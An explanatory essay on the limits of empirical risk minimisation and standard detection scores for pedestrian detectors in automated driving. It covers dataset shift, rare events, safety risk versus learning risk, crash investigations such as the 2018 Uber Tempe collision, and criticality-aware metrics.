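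Part of the reason is the geometry of the cameras. The front camera in nuScenes has a focal length of 1,266 pixels and Waymo's has 2,059. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 20 metres is about 108 pixels high in a nuScenes image and 175 in a Waymo image. In nuScenes, a pedestrian 175 pixels high would be only about 12 metres away. A network that has learned from nuScenes to judge distance from size will therefore place the Waymo pedestrian about 8 metres too close, unless it takes the focal length into account. This is more than covariate shift, because the same pixels have a different correct distance in the two datasets.

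Kotb and colleagues found another cause in the detector's design. StreamPETR starts its search from positions that it learned during training and can't change afterwards. On ONCE, whose camera has a wider view, the annotated objects covered an angle of 92.3 degrees, but StreamPETR's detections covered only 72.6, which left blind spots at the sides. Kotb and colleagues' own detector chooses its starting positions from each image and corrects for focal length. It averaged 12.3 mAP on the three unfamiliar datasets, compared with 6.0 for StreamPETR, but it scored 28.5 on nuScenes, so most of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data remained.

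Some of the gap between datasets comes from differences in convention that engineers can correct. *MUSDA* (2026) moved a lidar-camera detector from nuScenes to Waymo. Aligning the coordinate systems raised average precision for cars from 25.8 to 34.2, and removing lidar reflection strength from the input raised it further to 44.0. The same two steps lowered average precision for pedestrians from 17.3 to 12.2, a decline that the score for cars alone would not show.

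Accuracy scores can also stay level while a safeguard stops working. Patel and Jung set a threshold in clear weather to keep the share of wrong boxes below 10 per cent. The measured share was 9 per cent in clear weather and 17 per cent in rain. Yet the usual measure of how well the uncertainty values separate right boxes from wrong ones rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856. That measure doesn't depend on the number of wrong boxes, which increased in rain. The exact figures are uncertain because the analysis used only 24 rainy sequences and treated their frames as independent.

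### Traffic, seasons and sensors change

ERM also assumes that the distribution stays fixed after training. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which developers did not foresee and many datasets lack. A detector would generally label the rider as a pedestrian. Even if the bounding box is in the right place, software that predicts walking pace for every pedestrian could be wrong about where the rider will be in two seconds.

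Seasons change how often each condition occurs, even when nothing new appears. The overall error rate is the average of the rates in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs. With Patel and Jung's figures, the same detector would get 9.8 per cent of its boxes wrong if a tenth of the driving were in rain, and 13 per cent if half of it were.

Sensors also age, which slowly alters the pixels even when the world outside stays the same. Abrecht and colleagues list ageing as a mechanism but do not measure its effect on accuracy.

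### Rare events and heavy tails

Even a perfect i.i.d. sample leaves things out. If an event has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per scene, the chance that 100,000 independent scenes contain no example of it is

(1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37 per cent

The team would need to record about 300,000 scenes to have a 95 per cent chance of capturing the event at least once. One example is rarely enough for learning, and collecting a thousand would take about 100 million scenes. People or software would also have to search all those recordings for the event. The event also has little influence on training, because with batches of 16 scenes, a single example among 100,000 affects one training step in 6,250.

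A developer might accept missing one such event, but there are very many kinds of rare event, and how much they matter together depends on the tail of the distribution. In a light tail, probabilities fall off exponentially. Suppose, for example, that every scene shows one kind of situation and that each kind is half as common as the one before it. After the team has recorded 100,000 scenes, the chance that the next scene shows a new kind of situation is about 1 in 70,000.

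In a heavy tail, the probabilities fall more slowly. If the probability of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i², the chance that the next scene is of a new kind is about 1 in 460, and the team needs four times as much data to halve it. Nobody knows the exact shape of the tail for street scenes. Abrecht and colleagues nevertheless treat heavy tails as a particular challenge for driving data, because engineers can't ignore the events in them.

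### Fleets record drives that end safely

Driving data contain fewer accidents than chance alone would produce, because the driver of the recording car usually brakes or swerves in time when a situation becomes dangerous. The recording then shows a dangerous beginning and a safe end. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) investigates what a network learns from such data.

A driving world model generates video of what could happen next, given the current camera image and the car's intended path. Other software can use these videos to compare several paths before the car commits to one. The researchers had the models continue 100 recordings of real accidents from MM-AU, a dashcam dataset, starting each one from four different moments before the crash. When started half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in only 9 and 12 per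 cent of the scenes. In the others, the car typically left its intended path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing, and sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

The researchers then trained a model of their own on 7,700 clips of ordinary driving from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 showed crashes. They also changed the loss. World models of this kind learn by minimising the squared error between the generated video and the real one, in a compressed form, and most of each picture is background. The new loss multiplies the squared error at each location by

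W = 1 + qA

A is larger where there are boxes around other road users, and q is 1 if boxes are available for the frame and 0 otherwise. The background therefore keeps a weight of one, and road users get a higher weight.

This model generated a collision in 86 per cent of the accident scenes at half a second. It also generated one in 8 per cent of 50 uneventful MM-AU clips, compared with 2 per cent for Vista, and in at most 1 per cent of 100 nuScenes clips. The comparison somewhat favours this model because its training data included other MM-AU crashes. But its low collision rate on uneventful clips shows that it hadn't just learned that dashcam footage ends in a crash.

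The new model also led to better decisions. In six trials with a research van, a pedestrian dummy on a cart crossed the road, and the software had to choose whether to drive on or brake. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model led to braking at all 30 decision points, compared with 30 per cent of them for Vista. Before the crossing, Vista always led to the correct decision to drive on, while the new model led to premature braking three times. Generating one short video took 23 seconds, so the model can't yet run in a moving car.

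The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the crash videos from that of the loss. In a different test, generated road users, especially pedestrians, followed prescribed paths less closely without the extra weight on boxes. The training mix also has a drawback, because crashes are far more common in it than on the road. If one clip in 100,000 ended in a crash, a false collision rate of 1 per cent would produce more than a thousand false predictions for every correct one.

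The problem is milder for a pedestrian detector, because it has to recognise people rather than predict crashes. Ordinary recordings contain many people, although few of them are a metre in front of a moving car.

### How far more varied data close the gaps

Several of these losses shrink when the training data are larger and more varied. Wu and colleagues also trained their improved detector on the full nuScenes training set, which has 700 scenes, including some in Boston, in rain and at night.

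| Test scenes | mAP after training on clear days in Singapore | mAP after training on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 50.6 | 73.6 |
| Rain | 44.7 | 72.9 |
| Night | 44.2 | 46.9 |

For Boston and rain, the gap almost disappeared, although some of the gain must come from having three times as many scenes. The night score seems to have improved very little, but it greatly understates the detector's performance because some classes were missing. Over the seven classes that were present, the score would be about 67.

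Detectors that use only cameras do much worse in the dark, even when their training data include night scenes, and more data can't restore detail that a camera didn't record. Of two such detectors listed by Wu and colleagues, BEVDet scored 34.9 over all conditions and 12.0 at night, and PETR scored 37.0 and 17.2. Adjusting for the classes missing from the night scenes raises the night scores to about 17 and 25, still well below the overall scores.

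Variety can also help with unfamiliar datasets. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) compares detectors that locate objects in three dimensions from one image. On KITTI, a model trained on nuScenes was 75 per cent as accurate as one trained on KITTI. In the opposite direction, the figure was only 35 per cent. nuScenes has about 28,000 annotated training frames and KITTI's usual training set has 3,712, so size probably contributed as well as variety. The benchmark also found that recall, measured as the share of objects that a detector finds regardless of the class it assigns them, varied far less between datasets than mAP, so much of the lost accuracy came from misclassifying objects.

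Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images, has a mixed record. The world model in the survivorship study started from a general video generator and worked on images from the research van without further training. The detectors that Kotb and colleagues compared all started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, but they still lost most of their accuracy on another company's cameras.

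## How does safety risk differ from learning risk?

Better data alone would not make the detector safe. Suppose a team had a huge training sample whose distribution exactly matched conditions on the road. ERM would then give them a network with nearly the lowest learning risk available, but another network with a higher learning risk might still result in fewer people being injured.

### Exposure and severity

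Abrecht and colleagues compare learning risk with safety risk, which safety engineers define as the product of exposure and severity. Learning risk already includes exposure, because the data distribution determines how much each kind of scene counts. A standard loss does not include severity. Labelling a person as road is more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck, but cross-entropy does not weight the two mistakes differently. Developers who want to account for severity have to add it themselves.

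The difference is easier to see if we write both quantities as integrals. The learning risk is

R(h) = ∫∫ L(h(x), y) f(x, y) dy dx

where f is the probability density of images and labels in the distribution that produced the training sample. A matching expression for safety risk is

S(h) = N × ∫∫ C(x, h(x), y) g(x, y) dy dx

N is the number of situations the car meets in an hour, and g is their probability density in operation. C is the expected harm if the network returns h(x) in situation x, so it combines the chance of an accident with its severity. Here x has to include more than the image, since the harm also depends on things like the car's speed.

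| | Learning risk | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where the frequencies come from | The source of the training sample (f) | The conditions of use (g) |
| What each case contributes | The gap between output and label (L) | Expected harm to people (C) |
| Unit | Loss per image | Harm per hour |

Learning risk and safety risk would rank all detectors in the same order if f and g were equal and C were proportional to L. The scores from unfamiliar cities and cameras show how far f and g can differ. The difference between L and C matters even when the data are perfect.

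Because C multiplies g, a rare situation can add as much to the safety risk as a common one. For example, a situation that occurs once in 100,000 scenes and does 1,000 units of harm adds as much as one that occurs once in 100 scenes and does one unit. The possibilities that should determine what a car does next may therefore not be the most likely ones, a problem that *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) calls likelihood-risk mismatch.

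### Two detectors compared

In a hypothetical test, two detectors process images of 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 are so near that the car has to brake at once and 9,800 are far away. Detector A misses 5 per cent of each group. Detector B misses 4 per cent of the far pedestrians and 15 per cent of the near ones. Missing a near pedestrian counts as one unit of harm, and missing a far one counts as 0.01 because the car usually has several more seconds to detect that person.

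| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrians missed | 10 | 30 |
| Far pedestrians missed | 490 | 392 |
| All misses | 500 | 422 |
| Harm | 14.9 | 33.9 |

If every miss has a loss of 1, B has the lower empirical risk and ERM would choose it, although it does more than twice as much harm as A. A is still the safer detector if the weight of 0.01 is changed, as long as missing a far pedestrian does less than about a fifth of the harm of missing a near one.

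B has fewer misses only because near pedestrians are scarce. If they made up more than 9 per cent of the test instead of 2 per cent, B would have more misses than A. Developers can change this proportion deliberately. Besides weighting the loss, Abrecht and colleagues mention over- and undersampling the data to create an "adjusted exposure" that takes severity into account. If the team counts every near pedestrian 100 times, B's miss rate rises to 11.4 per cent, while A's stays at 5 per cent. However, these rates no longer show how often each detector misses someone on the road.

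### Varshney's objections to the average loss

Varshney makes four objections to relying on ERM for safety. Two are the problems with training data mentioned earlier: the sampling distribution is unknown, and the model's answers depend on inductive bias where samples are sparse. A carmaker can reduce the first problem by recording on the routes its cars will drive, but it can't record future traffic.

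The objection about sparse data depends partly on severity. If the training distribution matches the road, the car rarely enters a sparse region, so mistakes there add little to the learning risk, but they can add a lot to the safety risk if the harm is severe. Varshney and Alemzadeh cite a fatal collision in which a car on autopilot failed to brake for a truck. They attribute it to a very rare combination of the truck's height, its white colour under a bright sky and the positions of the vehicles on the road.

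Varshney also points out that learning theory describes averages over unlimited cases, while a deployed system meets a finite number. Suppose a diagnostic model has a true error rate of 1 per cent and doctors use it on only 20 patients. There is an 82 per cent chance that it makes no mistakes and an 18 per cent chance that it makes at least one, which would put its error rate on those patients at 5 per cent or more. The expected number of mistakes is still 0.2, as the learning risk implies. The argument is therefore a reason to consider bad outcomes as well as the average, but it doesn't show that the average is wrong.

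A large fleet of cars meets millions of pedestrians, but its errors average out only if they are independent. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that putting the same computer driver in every car creates a common cause of failure. A faulty software update or a power cut that disables traffic lights could lead to many severe accidents at once.

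Varshney's remaining objection is that the usual loss does not measure harm. More data would not fix this, because detector B would still do more harm than A after infinitely many examples from the right distribution. But developers need an estimate of the harm before they can include it in a loss. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list all the outcomes of a system such as a self-driving car, let alone to find out how much harm each would do. They recommend estimating severity from records of past accidents, as they did for surgical robots with 14 years of incident reports.

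### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

Varshney defines safety as the reduction of both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. In decision theory, a person who faces a risk doesn't know what will happen but knows the probabilities, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often pedestrians in a certain city cross the road behind parked vans. People could obtain this knowledge in principle, though it may be impractical. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance itself, such as random noise in a sensor, and more knowledge would not remove it.

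Machine learning researchers often use "epistemic" more narrowly. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review that compares their usage with that of physicists, explains that they usually mean uncertainty about a network's parameters, which more training data would reduce. An estimate of this uncertainty can be low even if the data came from the wrong distribution, and it can leave out possibilities that the model doesn't represent. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* warns that if a model has discarded the fact that something blocks the view, later risk calculations cannot reliably restore it.

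Varshney took the definition from safety engineering. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles that engineers use and argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain them. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, discusses the safety factor. With a safety factor of 2, engineers design a bridge to carry twice the greatest load they expect it to bear. Part of this reserve covers variations in loads and materials, which often have known probabilities. The rest covers errors in the theory, unknown ways of failing and human mistakes, for which engineers usually have no meaningful probabilities. Varshney looks for similar precautions in machine learning, such as letting a model decline to answer.

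Varshney also divides applications into two types. In Type A applications, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, mistakes can do serious harm. Their developers often have unrepresentative data, and the models make only a few predictions. In Type B applications, such as choosing the top story for a news site, mistakes do little harm and developers can train and test on billions of examples. He considers risk minimisation sufficient for Type B but not for Type A.

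A pedestrian detector doesn't fit this division well, because its mistakes can kill people but it makes a huge number of predictions. Varshney and Alemzadeh replaced the two types with three kinds of application: cyber-physical systems (including self-driving cars and surgical robots), decisions about people, and data products such as online advertising. They argue that cyber-physical systems have so many possible outcomes that training samples can't cover even a modest part of them. A detector can therefore process millions of images a day and still encounter situations its developers know almost nothing about.

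### From errors per frame to accidents per hour

A camera that records 10 frames a second delivers 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that is wrong in one frame out of 1,000 makes 36 errors an hour. The error rate per frame is the same whether these are 36 separate errors that each last a tenth of a second or the detector misses a single pedestrian for 3.6 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 50 metres in that time.

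A tracker, the software that connects detections over time, can bridge short gaps by predicting where a missed object should be. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how much this helps when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Their detector processed ten lidar frames a second, and the tracker lost an object only after nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they found that the shortest dangerous interruption to braking was 0.48 seconds, or about five frames. The detector therefore had to miss the vehicle in at least 14 frames to cause a dangerous interruption, out of no more than 55 in the whole approach.

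In uncrowded scenes from KITTI, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2 per cent of frames. To allow for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used an upper limit of 6.7 per cent. If misses in different frames are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is

P(at least 14 misses) = Σ (55 choose k) × 0.067^k × 0.933^(55 − k) ≈ 0.0000115

with the sum running from k = 14 to 55. That is about one approach in 87,000.

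To estimate a crash rate from this, they multiplied three factors: how often such approaches occur, how often the detector makes enough errors during one, and how often those errors end in a crash. They assumed one approach every 500 metres and, to be cautious, that those errors always end in a crash. With crowded scenes included, the upper limit was 2.2 crashes per 10 million frames, or about one crash in 125 hours of driving at 36,000 frames an hour.

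Almost nine-tenths of this figure comes from crowded scenes, although they made up only about 4 per cent of the data and the detector's measured miss rate in them was slightly lower, at 4.5 per cent. The test set contained only 67 crowded frames with a vehicle ahead, so the upper limit for the miss rate in these scenes was 11 per cent. Most of the calculated risk therefore reflects a lack of data, and the real crash rate could be far lower.

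The safety risk could also be higher, because misses are not always independent. Salay and colleagues note that if the detector misses an unusual car in one frame, it will probably miss it in all the following frames. Suppose that one stationary car in 10,000 is a kind the detector never recognises. This hardly changes the miss rate per frame, but it adds one dangerous approach in 10,000, almost nine times as many as independent misses cause in uncrowded scenes.

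Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works backwards from a safety target to the miss rate a network can have. The example is a camera system that warns pilots of no-entry signs while an aircraft is taxiing. The system confirms a sign if its network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, and it may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. If misses were independent across images, the network could miss the sign in 10 per cent of them and still meet this target.

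Pai proves that if every error has a loss of 1, the learning risk is exactly the probability of failure on one random image. But the safety target applies to the whole sequence, and Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent. Pai responds that the calculation only sets a requirement, which testers must then verify with realistic data. This would work only if they tested complete sequences. If the 10 per cent consisted of signs that the network missed in every image, the system would fail in one in ten taxi operations, 500 times the permitted rate.

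Tracking can also prolong an error. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a false detection that a tracker maintained for 19 seconds, about 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 8 metres per second. No single frame required hard braking, but the unnecessary speed reductions totalled about 26 km/h.

### What if the loss measured harm?

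A defender of ERM could accept all of this and attribute the problem to the loss function. If developers use C as the loss and sample data from the road, minimising the average loss means minimising expected harm, and the usual guarantees apply as long as the harm is bounded. This defence works for detectors A and B, because ERM would choose A if the loss used weights of 1 and 0.01.

In practice, though, C depends on the rest of the car as well as on the detector's errors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models cars with separate failure rates for perception and for the driving policy, the software that decides how the car moves. In two of the experiments, the policy's failure rate was 0.001 after a perception failure, compared with 0.00001 or less after correct detection. Perception failures were so rare that overall safety depended mostly on the policy's own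 failure rate. These rates are assumed rather than measured, but they show why C can change. If engineers improve the policy's response to missed objects, each miss becomes less harmful, and a network trained with the old values of C may no longer be the safest choice.

Harm also arises from sequences of errors, whereas ERM usually adds up losses for separate images. In Salay and colleagues' example, 13 misses do no harm but 14 can cause a crash, so no fixed weight per frame gives the right total. Developers could treat each drive as a single example, but they would then have far fewer examples, and hardly any would contain a serious accident. Exposure can also depend on the detector. Salay and colleagues point out that designers who know it performs poorly on busy roads could make the car avoid them.

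Even if a loss measured harm perfectly, minimising it would still give the wrong answer if the sample came from the wrong distribution. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, argue that this problem is worst for the largest losses, because they depend on small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate. Their method replaces the single estimated distribution with a credal set, the set of all distributions that are plausible given the data. It then chooses the prediction that does best under the worst of these distributions. The set is larger where there are few similar training examples. If it shrinks to one distribution and the user cares only about the average loss, the method reduces to minimising expected loss. ERM is therefore appropriate when developers have good reason to trust their estimate of the distribution and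 no special aversion to very bad outcomes.

### Can every uncertainty have a probability?

Bayesian decision theorists would object that developers don't need sets of distributions. They can assign a probability to each distribution that might be the true one. If θ stands for a possible distribution and p(θ) for how strongly the developer believes in it, the quantity to minimise is

∫ S(h, θ) p(θ) dθ

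which is again an expected harm. Varshney mentions that some decision theorists hold this view, but he keeps risk and uncertainty separate. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) question the position that "probability is perfect" in risk assessment. They consider whether a broader framework is needed, given that the analyst who works out the probabilities is usually not the person who makes the decision.

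The Titanic had lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its watertight compartments supposedly made it unsinkable. Hansson imagines an analyst calculating that a new ship is so safe that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they were expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis might be wrong. He finds it hard to see how a calculation could correct for the possibility of its own error.

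A Bayesian could reply that the engineer can simply include the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose the analysis gives a ship a one-in-a-billion chance of sinking, but the engineer sees a 1 per cent chance that it is badly wrong and the true figure is one in 1,000. The combined probability is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher and might well justify lifeboats. But this result depends almost entirely on two numbers for which the engineer has little evidence. If the chance of a bad error is 0.01 per cent, the combined probability is about a hundred times smaller.

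Data often can't determine such numbers. Hansson notes that two different probability distributions may fit test data on a material about equally well. The distributions are close for typical strengths but can differ greatly for the extreme values that matter for safety.

Neither side of this dispute supports relying on the average training loss alone. The Bayesian integral requires a judgement about conditions that the sample doesn't cover, which the empirical risk doesn't include. The two sides disagree in practice about what to do when the evidence for that judgement is weak. A Bayesian would still act on the best available probability, while Hansson would add a second barrier even if the calculated probability seemed to make it unnecessary.

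### Who bears the risk

Expected harm is a total, so it does not show who is harmed. Suppose that 8 of the 200 near pedestrians in the invented test use wheelchairs. A third detector, D, misses 490 far pedestrians, as A does, but the only near pedestrians it misses are the 8 wheelchair users. Its harm is 12.9, compared with 14.9 for A. If A's misses are spread evenly, D is safer for the other near pedestrians but raises a near wheelchair user's chance of being missed from 5 per cent to 100 per cent.

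Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer. They criticise the car industry for concentrating on net risk, the total number of deaths compared with human driving. In 2017, a German ethics commission set out the principle of positive risk balance, under which automated cars must cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman and Widen consider this necessary but insufficient. In one hypothetical case they describe, road deaths fall by half, but all the remaining victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also quote the researcher Goodall, who wrote in 2021 that an automated vehicle that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, even though it saved 900 lives overall. A 2020 report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face a higher risk, even if total harm falls.

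A net figure can also make automation look safer than it is by including the benefit of other equipment. Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars with a death rate 10 per cent below that of the general fleet, entirely because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. These cars are more dangerous with the automated driver switched on than with a person driving, but the braking still keeps their death rate below the fleet's. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

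There is a serious case for accepting fewer total deaths, whoever benefits. A 2017 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Groves, which Koopman and Widen discuss, popularised the idea of deploying automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, because more people would die while we waited for near-perfect cars. Rejecting the vehicle in Goodall's example would mean 900 more deaths. Koopman and Widen concede that limits on risk transfer may reduce the technology's benefits, but respond that the public is unlikely to accept cars that endanger vulnerable groups, and that courts don't excuse a negligent death because the driver has saved lives elsewhere. Their prediction about the public is plausible, but it rests largely on hypothetical cases, which they admit may be too specific to be likely.

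Developers can limit both total harm and how unequally it is distributed. Varshney and Alemzadeh propose capping a protected group's risk of harm at 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. Detector D would fail this test because it misses every near wheelchair user and no other near pedestrian.

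## Do standard test scores show which perception errors are dangerous?

Developers usually compare detectors by scores that count errors regardless of their possible consequences. Accident records are a good check on these scores because they describe errors that led to accidents.

### Three failures on the road

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a log of how the car's software classified her.

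| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
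| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the software changed the object's class, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not calculate that the woman was walking across the road. The design also made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, which was no longer possible. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit the pedestrian.

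The unstable classification contributed to the crash, but the design around it was mostly at fault. "Bicycle" was a reasonable label for a person pushing one. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the software first used that label, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits for automatic braking. A differently weighted training loss might have made the labels steadier, but it would not have restored the positions that the software discarded. Uber later changed the software to keep them. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). The human operator was looking at her phone, and the NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

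In the second case, which injured nobody, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024 while pulling over at low speed (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049*, 2024). Waymo recalled 672 vehicles, and the report described the defect as a possible failure to avoid "a pole or similar object". The trade publication The Robot Report reported that Waymo's update corrected an error that assigned "a low damage score" to the pole, and that the company's map had lacked the hard edge of the roadway.

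Weighting was literally at fault here, because the software underestimated how much damage a collision with the pole would do. But this was a score inside the driving software, not a weight in a training loss, and the software must have registered the pole to score it at all. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash (2024)*, a safety commentary, questions how such a score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. It guesses that the cars could drive down the middle of the alley without trouble, and the error mattered only when a car pulled over where the map wrongly showed a safe space.

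The most recent case looks more like a failure of recognition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in April 2026 in which Waymo cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Learning is a plausible cause, since temporary signs are probably scarce in recordings. System design may also have contributed, because the roadworks were planned and an up-to-date map might have kept the cars off the ramps. Official records don't always allow even this much analysis. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on Waymo cars that hit chains and gates, gives the cause only as "NR".

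In Tempe and in the alley, the software had detected the object that the car hit. A test that only counted how many objects the software found would have recorded a success in both cases.

### How the standard scores count errors

To score a detector, testers first decide which of its boxes match real objects. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box D and the true box G have in common, divided by the area that they cover together:

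IoU = |D ∩ G| / |D ∪ G|

For three-dimensional boxes, IoU can use volume instead of area. A perfect match has an IoU of 1, and *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual thresholds for counting a box as correct.

Suppose the rear of an 8-metre-long truck is 10 metres ahead of the car. If the detector places the truck's box one metre too far away, the predicted and true boxes share 7 of the 9 metres they cover together, so the IoU is 0.78. The IoU is the same if the box is one metre too near. Both predictions count as correct, but the first makes the braking software overestimate the distance to the truck by a metre.

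Once testers have matched the boxes, they calculate precision, the share of boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found. Both change with the confidence threshold, and average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve of precision P against recall R:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) cites surveys that found more than ten variants of the calculation, so two published mAP values may not be comparable.

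Neither precision nor recall depends on which object the detector missed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* compares a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a car 10 metres straight ahead on a collision course. If a test set contained only these two cars, a detector that found just one of them would have a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.5, and so an average precision of 0.5, whether it found the parked car or the one ahead.

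For the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), testers match boxes by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU. The score combines mAP with five average errors, measured on the objects that the detector found:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

NDS also accounts for errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a vehicle is parked. This makes it more informative than mAP, especially about speed, which other software needs to predict where an object will go. But it still gives the two detectors in the example the same score if they are equally accurate about the car each one finds.

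These scores are of some use in judging safety. A detector that found everything and placed every box perfectly would get full marks and make no dangerous errors. Gamerdinger and colleagues, who propose a replacement, accept that higher standard scores go with greater safety in most scenarios. The difficulty arises when developers must choose between imperfect detectors that make different mistakes.

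### How to calculate criticality

An object's criticality is how necessary it is to perceive that object correctly to avoid an accident. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) groups the existing measures of criticality into those based on distance, time and reachability.

Under the simplest rule, every object within the car's stopping distance is critical. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that distance is about 18 metres. The rule doesn't depend on how the other object is moving, so a stationary car and an oncoming one count equally if they are the same distance away.

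Time to collision (TTC) takes relative motion into account. It is the gap R divided by the closing speed Δv:

TTC = R / Δv

A car that is 20 metres away and approaching at 10 m/s has a time to collision (TTC) of two seconds. Researchers use thresholds between one and four seconds to decide whether an object is critical. The formula assumes that speeds stay constant. If one car follows another 10 metres behind, both at 50 km/h, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite. Yet if the front car brakes at 7 m/s² and the rear car doesn't react, they collide 1.7 seconds after the braking starts.

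TTC also doesn't show how hard the car has to brake. For another vehicle moving at a constant speed, the deceleration needed to avoid hitting it is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

where t is the reaction time. A closing speed of 20 m/s at 40 metres and one of 5 m/s at 10 metres both give a TTC of two seconds. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the first requires braking at 5.9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop, and the second at only 1.5 m/s².

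A reachable set contains every position that a road user could reach by a given time without exceeding certain limits on acceleration, so it doesn't assume that everyone keeps moving as they are now. If the sets of the car and another road user overlap, a collision is possible. A pedestrian standing at the kerb has no speed towards the road and therefore no finite TTC, but a reachable set covers the possibility that the pedestrian steps out. However, the sets grow quickly with time and soon overlap even where a collision is very unlikely.

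A different approach is to measure what an error does to the car's plan. The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. In 2020, Philion, Kar and Fidler proposed a planner-centric metric that runs a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detector's output, and compares the results. The planner gives a probability for each place where the car might be at several future moments. The metric adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero if they are identical:

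Σ p_true × ln(p_true / p_detected)

Suppose, for simplicity, that the planner has only two options, and gives braking a probability of 0.9 when the object list includes a pedestrian ahead and 0.1 when the detector has missed that pedestrian. The divergence is 1.76. If missing a distant parked car doesn't change the plan, the divergence is zero.

This approach accounts for lanes, speeds and the car's route without hand-made rules for each. But the result has no physical unit, as Kaul and colleagues point out, and it holds only for the planner that the testers used. Any error in how the planner handles hazards also affects the score. For example, if a planner treats utility poles as harmless, missing a pole barely changes its plan, so the miss is scored as harmless too.

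### Boxes that err in the dangerous direction

Liao and colleagues deal with the truck example directly. Their measure, uncompromising spatial constraints (USC), requires a predicted box to cover the real object's entire box when seen from the car, and to have its near side no farther away than the real one when seen from above. A planner that relies on such a box should react at least as cautiously as it would to the real object.

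Detectors rarely satisfy both constraints exactly, so the measure also has a graded form:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT, or intersection over ground truth, is the share of the real object's outline in the image that the predicted box covers. ADR, or average distance ratio, is the geometric mean of three ratios, each the true distance divided by the predicted distance and capped at 1. The distances are those from the car to the object's nearest point and to its two outermost visible corners. The truck box that is one metre too far away covers about 83 per cent of the outline and has an ADR of 0.91, which gives a USC of 0.75. The box that is one metre too near has a USC of 1.

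A detector could get full marks by placing every box directly in front of the car, which would then never move. USC also applies only to objects that the detector has found. Liao and colleagues therefore average it over objects and classes (mAUSC) and combine the result with the standard score:

NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mAUSC)

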